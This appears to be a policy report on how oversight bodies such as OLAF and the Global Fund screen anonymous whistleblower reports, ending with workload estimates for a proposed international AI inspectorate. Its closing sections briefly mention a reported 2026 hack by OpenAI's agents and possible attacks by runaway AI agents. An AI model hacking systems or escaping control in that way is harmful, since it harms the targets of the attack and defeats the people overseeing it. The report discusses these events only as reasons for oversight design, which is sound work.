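Researchers can measure how much reviewers distrust anonymous reports by giving them all the same written allegation and telling only some of them that the source is anonymous. Any difference between the two groups' ratings is then a reaction to anonymity.

### Reviewers who saw the same allegation

One experiment on how anonymous reports are judged drew press coverage in 2010 but can no longer be used as evidence. In *Effects of Anonymous Whistle-Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats on Investigations*, Hunton and Rose (2011) gave 83 members of audit committees, which oversee companies' accounts, an allegation that senior executives had committed financial reporting fraud. They varied whether the source was anonymous and how much the allegation threatened the committee member's reputation. They claimed that members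 found the anonymous version less credible and put fewer resources into investigating it.

The journal retracted the article in 2015. Hunton had generated the data, and his university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. According to Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), he provided nothing to support the data when asked, and Rose requested the retraction. The conclusion might still be right, but the article is not evidence for it or for the size of the effect.

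The best remaining evidence comes from a doctoral project that reused the same case with new participants. *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source* (Guthrie, 2008) tested 47 chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments, and 47 of their deputies. Participants averaged 13 years of internal audit experience. Each read one of four versions of the allegation. The source was either anonymous or named, and the wrongdoers had either exploited serious weaknesses in controls that the auditors had already evaluated or bypassed the controls. Exploited weaknesses reflect worse on the auditors.

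The executives rated the anonymous report as less credible, but they did not assign significantly fewer resources to it. Their comments suggest that they deliberately set their doubts aside and meant to investigate fully. They also rated the embarrassing version as less credible but gave it about the same resources.

Guthrie's summary lists which differences were significant but not how large they were. The finding on resources is weaker than it seems, because an experiment with 47 people on each side can easily miss a moderate difference. If the executives really gave anonymous reports 20 fewer hours on average, and their budgets had a standard deviation of 40 hours, an experiment of this size would miss the difference about a third of the time. The journal version, *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations* (2012), by Guthrie, Norman and Rose, has only 79 participants.

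The executives also gave up nothing by allocating more money to an investigation, and several commented that the audit committee would give them as much as the investigation needed. In a written case nothing else competes for that money, whereas an international investigations office has to choose among hundreds of files. Guthrie also concluded that audit committees may be less diligent than internal auditors, but that comparison relied on Hunton and Rose's data.

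Another experiment used highly experienced health-care investigators, whose job is closer to that of an international investigator. They played the part of an insurance investigator and read a caller's report that a medical provider had billed fraudulently. They found an anonymous caller less credible than a named one and were less inclined to follow up on the report. The difference in credibility fully accounted for the difference in willingness to follow up, so these investigators, unlike Guthrie's executives, said they would act on their doubts.

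Reviewers may judge a report by its source mainly when they have little other evidence. *Reject or Protect?*, a paper on how organisations respond to reports of workplace abuse, supports this indirectly. In one experiment, described in ASIS International's *Women's Workplace Abuse Complaints are Discounted More Than Men's, Researchers Find*, participants heard an AI-generated male or female voice make the same complaint about a coworker. They took the man's complaint more seriously when there was no supporting evidence, but treated the two alike when there was. If anonymity works the same way, a clerk who withholds her name should lose little credibility if she gives an invoice number, and more if she gives only a story. This is a guess, because the experiment varied gender rather than anonymity.

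In three experiments on sexual harassment, with 3,988 participants in total, participants found the accused more credible when told the accused's first name, but knowing a victim's first name did not make the victim more credible to them. Investigators learn much more than a first name from a named reporter, so these results only weakly contradict the others.

### Willingness to report

Only about half of the experiments and surveys of people's intentions support the usual argument for anonymous channels, that they bring in people who would otherwise stay silent. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review of research on whistleblowing intentions, covers eleven studies of the question. Five linked anonymous channels to a greater willingness to report, five found no increase compared with channels that protected the reporter's identity, and in the last one the seriousness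 of the wrongdoing mattered more than the channel.

Those five null results came from comparing anonymous reporting with something like confidential reporting. Participants may have been satisfied with a promise to keep their names secret, so the result could differ for a body whose promises people doubt.

Adding an anonymous channel may lower people's intention to report through any channel, according to Kaplan and Schultz's *Intentions to Report Questionable Acts*, as cited by Guthrie. Another experiment found that a financial reward could make people more likely to report and more willing to give their names, while an anonymous channel made no difference to whether they reported.

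Most of this research asks people what they would do in an imagined situation, where they risk nothing. That probably understates the value of anonymity, since the fear it relieves is mostly absent. *Influences on students' decisions to report cheating* avoids part of the problem by measuring whether students actually reported cheating in a laboratory, and it too found no significant difference between anonymous and named channels. But a student who reports a stranger in a laboratory risks much less than an employee who reports her employer.

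In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone and tested several ways of making it safer to complain. In one version, the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints, so a worker whose complaint came to light could blame the computer. Reports of physical harassment rose by 290%, from 1.5% of workers to about 6%, and those of sexual harassment rose by 271%, from 1.8% to almost 7%. Removing the information that identified a worker's team, which is closer to ordinary anonymity, did not significantly increase reporting.

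Workers had a good deal to report that they wouldn't reveal when asked directly, even when the survey collected fewer identifying details. But a survey that adds false complaints at random can't simply replace a tip line. The researchers know how often the survey creates a false complaint, so they can estimate how common harassment is, but no single complaint proves that harassment occurred. If 6 of 100 workers complain and the survey turns a fifth of the other 94 answers into complaints, an investigator would receive about 25 complaints and couldn't tell which 6 were real.

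About half of the reports to a typical company hotline are anonymous, which seems to contradict the null results. Both can be true if many anonymous reporters would have reported anyway but prefer not to give their names. The company then gets the same number of reports and can question fewer of the people who sent them. If the reporters would otherwise have stayed silent, each report is a gain even if most turn out to be wrong. Counting anonymous reports doesn't distinguish between these cases.

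### False reports

Unlike hotline records, an experiment can show how often people report wrongdoing that did not happen. Wallmeier and Promann (2025), in *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection*, had 147 students in Hamburg play a game for small cash payments. A "manager" could embezzle money from a third party. An "employee" decided whether to report her if she did and if she didn't. An authority investigated every report, which cost the manager something even if she was innocent. The two then played a trust game in which the manager could share money with the employee or take some of his.

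The researchers varied the employee's protection. Under anonymity, the manager learned of a report only after the trust game, when she could no longer punish him for it. Under immunity, she could not take money from an employee who had reported her. The final column below is calculated from the published averages and is approximate.

| Protection | Would report real embezzlement | Would report an innocent manager | Managers who embezzled | Reports that were true |
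|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% | 79% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% | 64% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% | 47% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% | 13% |

Anonymity alone raised both true and false reporting, but neither change was statistically significant. Only 38 employees played under anonymity, compared with 60 without it, so the experiment could have missed real effects. Immunity clearly raised both kinds of reporting, and it gave employees a reason to lie because a false report protected their money.

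The share of true reports fell partly because protection deterred embezzlement. With both kinds of protection, managers embezzled only 8% of the time, so employees had few true reports to make. Even if employees had accused innocent managers no more often than they did without protection, only about 37% of reports would have been true. A low substantiation rate can therefore be a sign that misconduct has become rare.

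Two features of the game limit the comparison with anonymous reports to international bodies. The game hid the report from the accused for a while, which is closer to confidentiality than to anonymity. Because the authority investigated everything, nobody had to decide whether to believe a report.

In a laboratory game in *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), an employer could misbehave, an employee could report it, and a prosecutor chose whether to investigate. Employees who reported could not lose their jobs, so unproductive employees had a reason to make unfounded claims. They did so, prosecutors responded to reports less often, and the expected fall in misbehaviour did not happen. When the researchers protected only employees whose reports an investigation had confirmed, there were far fewer unfounded claims and less misbehaviour.

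The protection in that game was job security, which an employee can't claim anonymously. Anonymous reporters lack this motive to lie but may have others. *Interventions to address unprofessional behaviours between staff in acute care*, a review of measures to improve conduct in hospitals, warns that groups of staff can use anonymous systems to target a colleague with false reports. It suggests triage as a remedy but gives no figure for how often such false reports occur.

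### How much doubt is justified

Reviewers in these experiments trusted anonymous reports less than signed reports of the same facts. One objection is that this is prejudice, because whether an invoice matches the warehouse records doesn't depend on who pointed it out. People who report anonymously may also be those with the most to fear, in which case the prejudice would most affect reports about powerful people.

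The counterargument is that a signature is itself evidence a reviewer should consider. Someone who signs risks a job or a contract and can face consequences for lying, while an anonymous author risks little. In the hotline records, companies confirmed 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of signed ones.

The right discount for anonymity depends on what the reviewer has already taken into account. The hotline gap amounts to roughly halving the odds that a report is true (from 50:50 to 34:66). Suppose a reviewer would give a detailed report a 60% chance of being true if it were signed. Halving the odds lowers that to 43%. But part of the gap exists because anonymous reports are vaguer or arrive through weaker channels, and this reviewer can already see that the report is detailed, so applying the whole gap counts the same weakness twice. If three-quarters of the gap came from things the reviewer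 can see, the right figure would be about 56%.

Reviewers could also be causing part of the gap. If investigators try less hard on anonymous reports, they will confirm fewer of them, and the lower rate will then seem to justify trying less hard. Guthrie's executives claimed not to do this, and the hotline records partly support this claim, since companies keep anonymous cases open at least as long as named ones. First impressions of credibility matter much more at OLAF or the World Bank, though, because they investigate so few of the reports they receive.

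An office can also have good reason to give an anonymous report lower priority without doubting it, since investigators will confirm fewer cases in the same number of hours when nobody can question the author. If reviewers record this lower priority as low credibility, the office can't tell whether it needs better evidence or a way to contact the author.

None of these experiments can show that reviewers discount anonymous reports too much. The allegations in the written cases are neither true nor false, so there is no correct rating to compare with people's ratings. The Hamburg game has true and false reports but no reviewer, and Mechtenberg and colleagues' game has both kinds of report and a reviewer but no anonymity. A field test would need real companies and invented tips. Compliance Week's *When academic studies and hoax hotline claims go off the rails* describes how a doctoral student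 in Singapore tried this, sending fabricated anonymous allegations to companies to measure their response and leaving hundreds of unwitting recipients to pay for the follow-up.

The harm from excessive doubt is easiest to see among weak reports, which make up most of what an international body receives. Suppose an office receives 100 anonymous reports, each of which would have a 10% chance of being true if somebody had signed it. A reviewer who halves the odds because the reports are anonymous expects about 5 to be true. If only a quarter of the hotline gap is due to anonymity, about 9 are true. If the office examines only reports with at least a 7% chance of being true, the reviewer's estimate would lead it to dismiss all 100, including those 9, and avoid 100 preliminary assessments. That would be a poor decision if even one of the 9 was about patients who had been given fake medicine, but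 a reasonable one if all 9 were about inflated taxi receipts.

*Cooperation & Liaison between Universities & Editors (CLUE)*, guidance on handling allegations of research misconduct, recommends judging anonymous allegations on their merits. It accepts that institutions need reassurance that a complaint is not a personal vendetta, and suggests asking the sender for more evidence before deciding whether to proceed. It recommends the same approach for named complainants. This is sensible advice when the sender can reply. If not, the reviewer can still look for one easily checked fact in the report, such as an invoice number, and decide whether to proceed after checking it.

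## What outside reviews show about dismissed reports

A dismissed report can be true, because offices also dismiss reports that are too vague, too minor or another body's responsibility. If no other body takes up a true report, the case is missed.

None of the international bodies appears to publish a count of missed cases. To count them, an office would have to investigate the reports it had dismissed. The number matters because an office can raise its substantiation rate by missing more cases.

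### How strict screening raises the rate

Suppose a body receives 1,000 reports, 100 of which are true, and its investigations always reach the correct conclusion. With a lax screen it investigates 80 true reports and 180 false ones, and with a strict screen it investigates 40 true reports and 20 false ones.

| | Lax screen | Strict screen |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations opened | 260 | 60 |
| Confirmed cases | 80 | 40 |
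| Substantiation rate | 31% | 67% |
| Yield | 8% | 4% |
| Missed cases | 20 | 60 |
| False reports investigated | 180 | 20 |
| True reports among those dismissed | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 60 of 940 (6.4%) |

The strict screen more than doubles the substantiation rate, from 31% to 67%, but it also triples the number of missed cases. An outsider who saw only the substantiation rates would probably conclude that the strict office was doing better work. That office could also correctly claim that 94% of its dismissals (880 of 940) were right, even though it missed 60% of the true reports. Most reports in the example are false, so even a careless screen gets most dismissals right.

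A higher substantiation rate can also come from better screening. Suppose the body phones everyone who left a number, and as a result investigates 80 true reports and 40 false ones. Its published substantiation rate is again 67%, but it misses 20 cases instead of 60.

The substantiation rate can also rise without any change in the screen if more of the incoming reports are true. The lax screen lets through 80% of true reports and 20% of false ones. If 200 of the 1,000 reports were true instead of 100, investigators would open 160 true and 160 false cases, and the substantiation rate would be 50% instead of 31%.

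Real investigations don't always find the truth. If they confirmed only four in five of the true reports they looked into, the two substantiation rates would fall to 25% and 53%, and some true reports would be rejected after an investigation instead of before one.

### What a target rewards

Any target for the substantiation rate, such as the Global Fund's 70%, gives an office a reason to dismiss doubtful reports. The strict office in the example is three points short of 70%. Suppose it drops the ten cases it is least sure of, and four of those are true. It would then meet the target by confirming 36 of 50, or 72%, but it would miss four more true cases.

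If an office confirms 70% of its cases, opening one with a 50% chance of being true will lower its expected rate, regardless of how much harm is alleged. An allegation that a clinic is selling donated medicine counts the same in that rate as one about an inflated hotel bill.

A target for the substantiation rate also gives an office a reason to reject anonymous reports. In the company hotline records, the typical organisation confirmed 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. An office that opened 50 investigations of each kind and got those results would confirm 42 of the 100. If it stopped opening anonymous cases, its substantiation rate would rise to 50%, but it would lose 17 confirmed cases.

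Managers who set such a target may reasonably reply that investigators are scarce. Moving from the strict screen to the lax one adds 200 investigations and 40 confirmed cases, or five investigations for each additional confirmed case, compared with one and a half under the strict screen. If each investigator completes six cases a year, as the UN's oversight office assumes, the strict screen needs 10 investigators and the lax screen about 43. An office with 10 investigators that opened all 260 cases would leave most of them waiting.

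Wrongful investigations also do harm, and the lax screen adds 160 investigations of false reports. OLAF's Supervisory Committee says a needlessly long investigation can have serious consequences for the procedural rights of the person under suspicion. It also notes that nobody can go to the EU courts to challenge a decision by OLAF's Director-General to open or close an investigation.

People under investigation by OLAF can complain to the Controller of procedural guarantees, an independent official whose post the EU created in a 2020 reform. In 2024 the Controller received 23 complaints from nine individuals and three organisations (Controller of procedural guarantees, 2025). They complained, for example, that OLAF had not told them they were under investigation, had not heard their side, had been biased, or had taken too long. The Controller accepted seven complaints in full and three in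 part.

Twelve complainants is a small number for an office that had 333 investigations running for more than a year in 2024, but the deadlines are tight and seven complaints missed them. People must complain within a month of learning the relevant facts, and no later than a month after the investigation closes. OLAF has no duty to tell them that it has closed a case with findings, so some may lose the right to complain before they know they need it. According to *OLAF's Controller of Procedural Guarantees*, an article in the journal eucrim, experience has confirmed the need for the post.

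Whether the lax screen is worth the extra investigations depends on the subject of the reports. Five investigations, four of which find nothing, may be justified to stop the theft of malaria medicine, but they aren't justified to recover an overclaimed rent subsidy. This is a reason to screen minor reports strictly and serious ones laxly, which a single target for all cases discourages. A shortage of investigators can justify a strict screen, but the resulting substantiation rate still doesn't measure quality.

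### OLAF's dismissals and the prosecutors

The European Court of Auditors carried out the most extensive outside review of OLAF's dismissals. It asked whether EPPO had seen the 2,314 registered reports that OLAF dismissed from 2022 to 2024. This matters because only EPPO can ultimately decide whether an allegation involves a crime within its remit, and a prosecutor may see part of a larger fraud in an irregularity that OLAF considers too thin to pursue.

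OLAF checked 62 of the dismissed reports with EPPO, which didn't know about 40 of them. OLAF sent no crime report on those 40 because it saw no suspected crime in them, so EPPO had no chance to disagree. For the other 2,252 dismissed reports, nobody can tell whether EPPO received the allegation.

In these checks, OLAF asks only whether EPPO is already investigating the same people or projects. EPPO can answer that without having assessed the allegation, so even the 62 checks were not second opinions.

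The auditors also mention five allegations that OLAF dismissed and EPPO went on to investigate. These dismissals were not necessarily mistakes. The auditors count the five among the 162 cases that OLAF transferred to EPPO, along with 143 crime reports and 14 checks, so OLAF seems to have told EPPO about them and left the matter to the prosecutors. The auditors do not state how the five investigations ended, so EPPO's decision to investigate doesn't show that the allegations were true.

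If 1% of the 2,252 unchecked allegations concerned crimes that EPPO would have pursued, and EPPO did not hear of them from anyone else, it missed about 23 cases. At 5%, it missed about 113, not far below the number OLAF transferred. The auditors could not judge which figure is closer to the truth because they had no access to OLAF's case files. Their analysis of dismissals also leaves out the almost three-quarters of reports that OLAF turned away at the first screening.

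The auditors recommended a central repository for all fraud allegations, to be in place by the end of 2028. It could reduce duplicate work and make missed cases easier to find. If OLAF and EPPO received the same allegation and one dismissed it while the other confirmed it, someone could look up why. Some of those disagreements would reflect the offices' different remits, but others would be errors. OLAF's duty to report crimes to EPPO was still under discussion in 2026, when the Supervisory Committee issued an opinion on it.

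### The dismissed harassment complaints

OLAF's Supervisory Committee, which can read the case files, examined 20 dismissed harassment complaints and nine completed investigations in a review covering 2018 to 2023. The Committee wanted to know whether OLAF was the right body to investigate harassment and what OLAF's involvement added. It began the review after OLAF's Director-General reported difficulties with some harassment cases that could have jeopardised his independence.

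The Committee found that OLAF followed the rules when it left complaints about ordinary staff and middle managers to their own institutions. OLAF considered investigating these complaints itself a disproportionate use of staff. The Committee saw value in OLAF investigating senior officials, because their own institutions might not be impartial.

Whether any of the 20 became a missed case depends on what the institutions did next, which the Committee's activity report does not cover. Some may have been missed, because an institution that resists an outside inquiry may also be reluctant to run its own. In two of the harassment cases it analysed, the Committee found that an institution had clearly failed to cooperate with OLAF, which delayed the investigations.

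A finding that 20 dismissals followed the rules is also a poor guide to OLAF's other dismissals, because the Committee chose harassment cases, and harassment leaves different evidence from fraud. Another institution can take over a harassment complaint about its own employee, but it may have less evidence to work with when it receives an anonymous letter about a rigged tender.

OLAF needs "sufficient suspicion" to open an investigation. In 2024 the Committee also recommended changes to how OLAF's draft investigation guidelines treated this standard. It asked for specific attention to the different sources of incoming information and to the work done during selection. In March 2025 OLAF's Director-General told the Committee that the revised guidelines were ready but that wider discussions about the EU's anti-fraud bodies had delayed their adoption. If the threshold isn't clearly written down,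 screening could become stricter or laxer over the years without anyone deciding that it should.

### Checks on closed investigations

OLAF has an internal Review Team that gives an opinion before an investigation closes. The Supervisory Committee compared these opinions with the files in 44 closed cases that had each lasted more than three years. Some opinions mentioned periods of inactivity or the complexity of the case without explaining either. Others said there were no signs of undue delay, although the files suggested otherwise.

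This finding was about delay, and the Review Team may be better at judging evidence. But a gap of several months in a file is much easier to spot than a wrong decision about a witness. If internal reviewers sometimes passed over such gaps, an office's assurance that its dismissals are sound also deserves some caution.

### Who can contest a dismissal

People who report wrongdoing cannot complain to the Controller of procedural guarantees, because her mandate excludes informants and witnesses. She also leaves it to OLAF to assess the evidence and reach conclusions. Her work can therefore reveal that OLAF treated a suspect unfairly, but not that it dismissed a true report.

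Under the rules for EU officials, EU staff can also complain to OLAF's Director-General about decisions that adversely affect them. OLAF handled three such complaints in 2024. Two came from people it had investigated, who wanted compensation, and one came from an informant whose report it had dismissed. The Supervisory Committee concluded that OLAF had given all three sufficient explanations. This doesn't show whether the dismissed report was true, because OLAF could have given adequate reasons for dismissing a true report.

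One complaint in a year is not evidence that OLAF's dismissals are accurate. OLAF dismissed about 770 registered reports a year from 2022 to 2024, and more than half of all registered reports came from private parties, who can't use the staff procedure. Anonymous authors who left no address won't receive an explanation, and they would have to give up their anonymity to contest a dismissal under the staff rules. The European Ombudsman also handles complaints about OLAF, but the Committee's report doesn't give their number.

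An office therefore hears much more about investigations it shouldn't have opened than about reports it shouldn't have dismissed. A wrongly accused person can complain to an official. If the office wrongly dismisses the warehouse clerk's letter about the missing mosquito nets, the people who don't get nets will probably never know that she wrote it. Over time, this could lead an office to screen reports more strictly, even if nobody set it a target.

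### The assessment of the Global Fund's investigators

Outside assessors examined the Global Fund's investigators between November 2024 and April 2025, and spent 12 days on site. Their conclusions, which the Global Fund published, were that the office generally conformed with the common principles for international investigators, and that its whole process, including the screening of complaints, had reached the highest of five maturity levels.

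The rating describes how the office organises its work. The assessors acknowledged that no internationally accepted scale exists for investigations, so they adapted one from software engineering. The scale measures whether a process is documented, standardised, measured and continually improved. An office could meet all of these criteria and still apply a threshold that consistently rejects half of the true reports it gets.

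The assessors also read seven published investigation reports with their confidential working papers, and the investigators presented the cases to them. They looked at structure, clarity and coherence, and stated that they "did not evaluate the substance of investigative outcomes". All seven titles name a failure or abuse, such as embezzlement, collusion or sexual exploitation, so the sample can't include a case that investigators wrongly dismissed.

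The reviewers interviewed the screening staff, examined the complaints system and went through the procedure. They thought that screening had improved and become more sophisticated since it moved out of the investigations unit in January 2023. The published assessment doesn't describe any attempt to reopen dismissed complaints. One of the office's internal procedures covers quality control, but its title refers to investigations.

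### Re-testing a random sample

None of these reviewers investigated a random sample of dismissed reports to see how many were true. An office may have done so without publishing the results. Until someone publishes such results, the share of true reports that these bodies dismiss is unknown, and the substantiation rate can't be used in its place.

In the strict office of the invented example, an inspector would test the screen by drawing 100 of the 940 dismissed reports and having them investigated as if they had passed. About six should turn out to be true. Allowing for chance, that result would mean between 20 and 120 missed cases among the 940. The estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show a problem that the 67% substantiation rate does not reveal. If none of the 100 were true, the office could be fairly confident that it had missed fewer than about 30.

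The strict office opens only 60 investigations a year, so adding 100 in one year would almost triple its work. It could instead sample 20 reports a year and combine the results over five years, or check one fact in each report, such as whether an invoice matches a delivery, and investigate fully only when that fact holds up.

Having a second person reread the files would be even cheaper, but it would mainly measure whether the two reviewers agree, because both will dismiss a true report if it is too vague.

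Dismissed anonymous reports need their own sample, because investigators still can't question the people who sent them, so the re-test may miss some true ones. Even so, comparing separate samples of anonymous and named dismissals would give an international body its first direct evidence of whether it misses more cases when it doesn't know who sent the report.

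## The triage workload of an AI inspectorate

No AI inspectorate exists yet, so a new one would have no dismissed reports to re-test. On 3 December 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was still calling for a global AI safety board and would not say whether governments had agreed to create one, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). Planners therefore have to estimate an inspectorate's workload from other bodies' records and the few channels that already take reports about AI.

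### What governments and researchers have proposed

The Canadian board would follow the model of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. A board like that might never inspect anyone. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney wants international cooperation to produce "at a minimum" monitoring methods and shared lessons from AI incidents, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. In October, about 400 scientists proposed a body that would go further by setting standards for containing AI systems capable of hacking and keeping a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

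Six governments and ten AI companies have signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", in which the companies promise early warnings and some independent testing. The American and Chinese governments have not signed, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has yet explained how the signatories will enforce it. The EU is pressing for a global pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

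Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways for states to check each other's compliance. Three rely on hardware, such as devices that intercept the data passing between AI chips, and three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programs relatively simple and ready to use, with precedents in other fields, while the hardware methods still need a lot of research. Similarly, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs as highly feasible in under a year. It suggests offering asylum to people who report violations, and setting up channels that work even under intense state surveillance.

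According to Baker and colleagues, the weakness of whistleblower programs is that their success depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. If each insider independently has a 1% chance of reporting, a secret project with 10 insiders has about a 10% chance of producing at least one report. With 100 insiders the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. These figures are too optimistic, because real insiders aren't independent and a government would choose the most loyal people and watch them. But the figures show that a whistleblower program could work with very few reports, as long as someone reads them properly.

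### Channels that already exist

The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI law, runs the closest thing to an AI tip line, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People with a professional connection to the providers the office supervises can use it to write anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox.

The public uses a separate form, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a third channel, for companies that build products on another company's general-purpose model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. Separate channels help triage by keeping anonymous insiders' tips out of the general queue, and requiring a name probably discourages some idle messages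 from the public.

A California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review the developers' reports and may review those from the public, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. An office short of staff would presumably read the public's reports last.

SB 53 also protects employees who report, but only a few of them. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* explains that late amendments limited protection to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, who often outnumber employees in the industry, get no protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the law, defended a limit, arguing that the more people the law protects, the more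 might use it unfairly against companies. The law's definitions also limit which incidents it covers. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that they did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents.

Neither the AI Office nor California appears to publish how many reports it has received. The nearest benchmark comes from EU competition law, and its source is weak. AI CERTs, a certification company, says whistleblowers filed 20 reports in 2024 under the Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest online platforms, and that the EU's antitrust channel receives about 100 messages a year.

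### How many reports would arrive

A rough formula for the annual intake is:

reports received = covered staff × reports per 100 staff ÷ 100 + messages from the public

Covered staff are the people whose work falls under the agreement and who might see a breach. If the agreement covers only the companies that train the most advanced models, it might have 20,000 covered staff. Baker and colleagues' methods also involve chips and data centres, and adding the staff of chip makers and cloud companies could bring the total to 200,000. Both numbers are assumptions.

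The reporting rate is harder to choose. The median company in NAVEX's hotline data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025, but most concerned workplace matters that an inspectorate would have no reason to see. Staff are also much less likely to use a formal outside channel than a friendly internal one. The European Commission's confidential counsellors have received 960 reports about harassment since September 2024, from a workforce of about 30,000 (Tastan Sevinc, 2026, *EU Commission records nearly 1,000 harassment-related complaints since 2024*). That is about 500 a year, or 1.7 per 100 staff, compared with 20 to 25 formal complaints a year, or less than 0.1 per 100. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a victim, a witness and a manager might each contact a counsellor about the same incident.

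The low case uses 0.1 reports per 100 staff. The high case uses 1.65, which assumes that every hotline report also reaches the inspectorate. For messages from the public, the low case assumes 400 a year, about what the Global Fund receives from all sources, and the high case assumes 4,000, close to the numbers at OLAF and the World Bank.

The low case produces 20 reports from staff, the same number as the Digital Markets Act channel, and 420 reports in total. The high case produces 3,300 from staff and 7,300 in total. The low reporting rate is probably closer to the truth. With 200,000 staff, that rate would produce 200 staff reports. Adding 4,000 messages from the public would make the inspectorate's intake about the same as OLAF's.

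The UN's refugee agency received 100,000 messages in 2025 and counted only 1,816 as complaints of misconduct. An AI inspectorate with a public form might similarly hear from thousands of people about lost jobs, copied artwork and rude chatbots.

### From reports to staff

The next table applies OLAF's rates to both cases. OLAF registers 26% of the reports it receives and opens investigations into 17% of those it registers. Each screener handles about 1,080 reports a year, and each assessor handles about 43 registered reports. For investigators, the table uses the UN oversight office's planning assumption of six completed cases a year.

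| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Covered staff | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Reports per 100 staff | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| Reports from staff | 20 | 3,300 |
| Messages from the public | 400 | 4,000 |
| All reports received | 420 | 7,300 |
| Registered after the first screening | 109 | 1,898 |
| Investigations opened | 19 | 323 |
| Screeners needed | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Assessors needed | 2.5 | 44 |
| Investigators needed | 3.1 | 54 |
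| Total staff | 6 | 105 |

The totals leave out managers, lawyers, translators and the engineers who would have to interpret technical evidence. Even so, the high case, which needs 51 people for triage alone, looks large next to existing AI regulators. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counts 40 of the whole office's 140 staff as working on AI safety.

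The inspectorate's staffing needs depend as much on the share of reports it investigates as on the number it receives. At the World Bank's rates, the high case would need about 40 staff instead of 105, because the Bank's first screening lets through only 9% of reports. By contrast, the UN's oversight office assigned 23% of its reports outside peace operations for investigation, many of them from staff. If the inspectorate did the same with its 3,300 staff reports, it would open 759 investigations and need about 127 investigators for those alone.

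### How many files are open at once

If two files arrive every day and each stays open for ten days, about 20 are open at any time. In general:

open files = arrivals per day × days per file

Queueing theorists call this Little's law. It holds for averages, provided the office closes files as fast as they arrive.

The estimate of about 57 open reports at the Global Fund uses this formula. OLAF registered 3,317 reports over three years, or about 1,106 a year, which at 58 days each implies about 176 open files. The auditors counted 135 at the end of 2024. The estimate is higher partly because it uses a three-year average, and OLAF received fewer reports in 2024 than in 2022. If OLAF registered 26% of the 3,844 reports it received in 2024, the formula gives about 160 open files. A quiet December could explain the rest of the difference. The rough match suggests that OLAF's 58 days are calendar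 days, because 58 working days would imply almost 300 open files.

At OLAF's pace, the inspectorate would have about 17 registered files open in the low case and 302 in the high case.

The formula stops working when an office falls behind. The International Organization for Migration received 2,803 allegations in a year and closed 1,915, and its open cases more than doubled. Suppose the inspectorate in the high case had 36 assessors instead of 44, a shortfall of 18%. They would complete 1,548 files a year while 1,898 arrived, so the 302 open files would grow to about 650 in a year. A report arriving then would wait about five months instead of two.

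### How AI cases would differ

These estimates assume that reports about AI would resemble reports about bed nets and rigged tenders. AI reports would differ in several ways, some of which would make triage easier.

People who report from inside AI companies would mostly be experts. An engineer who writes that a company trained a model on 20,000 undeclared chips between March and June has given an investigator almost everything needed for the desk check. EPPO, whose registered reports come mainly from police, tax and customs offices, opened investigations into 59% of them, compared with 17% at OLAF. The share might be similarly high for reports from AI company staff, which would mean fewer wasted assessments and more investigations for an inspectorate.

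Expert reporters are also easy to identify. Only 30 people might know about a training run, so the company could work out which of them sent an anonymous report. Narrow legal protection reduces the number of reports further. If only 1,000 of the 20,000 staff in the low case had safety roles that entitled them to protection, and only they reported, the inspectorate could expect one staff report a year.

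The evidence would often be in computer logs, which record when a program ran and on which chips. As with false expense claims, anonymity should therefore matter less than in harassment cases. But the accused company holds the logs and could delete or alter them while the report waits in a queue. Baker and colleagues' hardware methods would help, because an independent record of power use or chip activity would let investigators check a tip without relying on the company.

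Existing bodies can refer many of their reports elsewhere. The UN's oversight office referred or redirected 49% of its reports outside peace operations, mostly to managers and other organisations. An AI inspectorate could refer a minor paperwork breach, but it couldn't ask a government to investigate a secret project run by that government. The inspectorate would therefore have to handle the most serious reports itself, and investigate a larger share of them than its overall referral rate would suggest.

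There would also be new motives for false reports. A company could accuse a rival to slow it down, and a state could do so to get inspectors into a competitor's data centre. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without proper limits can expose sensitive information, so an unfounded investigation could seriously harm an innocent company as well as waste the inspectors' time.

An inspectorate also has to triage tips quickly enough to act on them. Baker and colleagues define large-scale computing as thousands of chips running for several months. If somebody reports a forbidden 90-day training run on its 30th day and triage takes 50 days, the inspectorate will have only 10 days left before the run ends. According to eucrim, the AI Office gives whistleblowers feedback on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The run would be over by either deadline. An attack by runaway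 AI agents might last only days.

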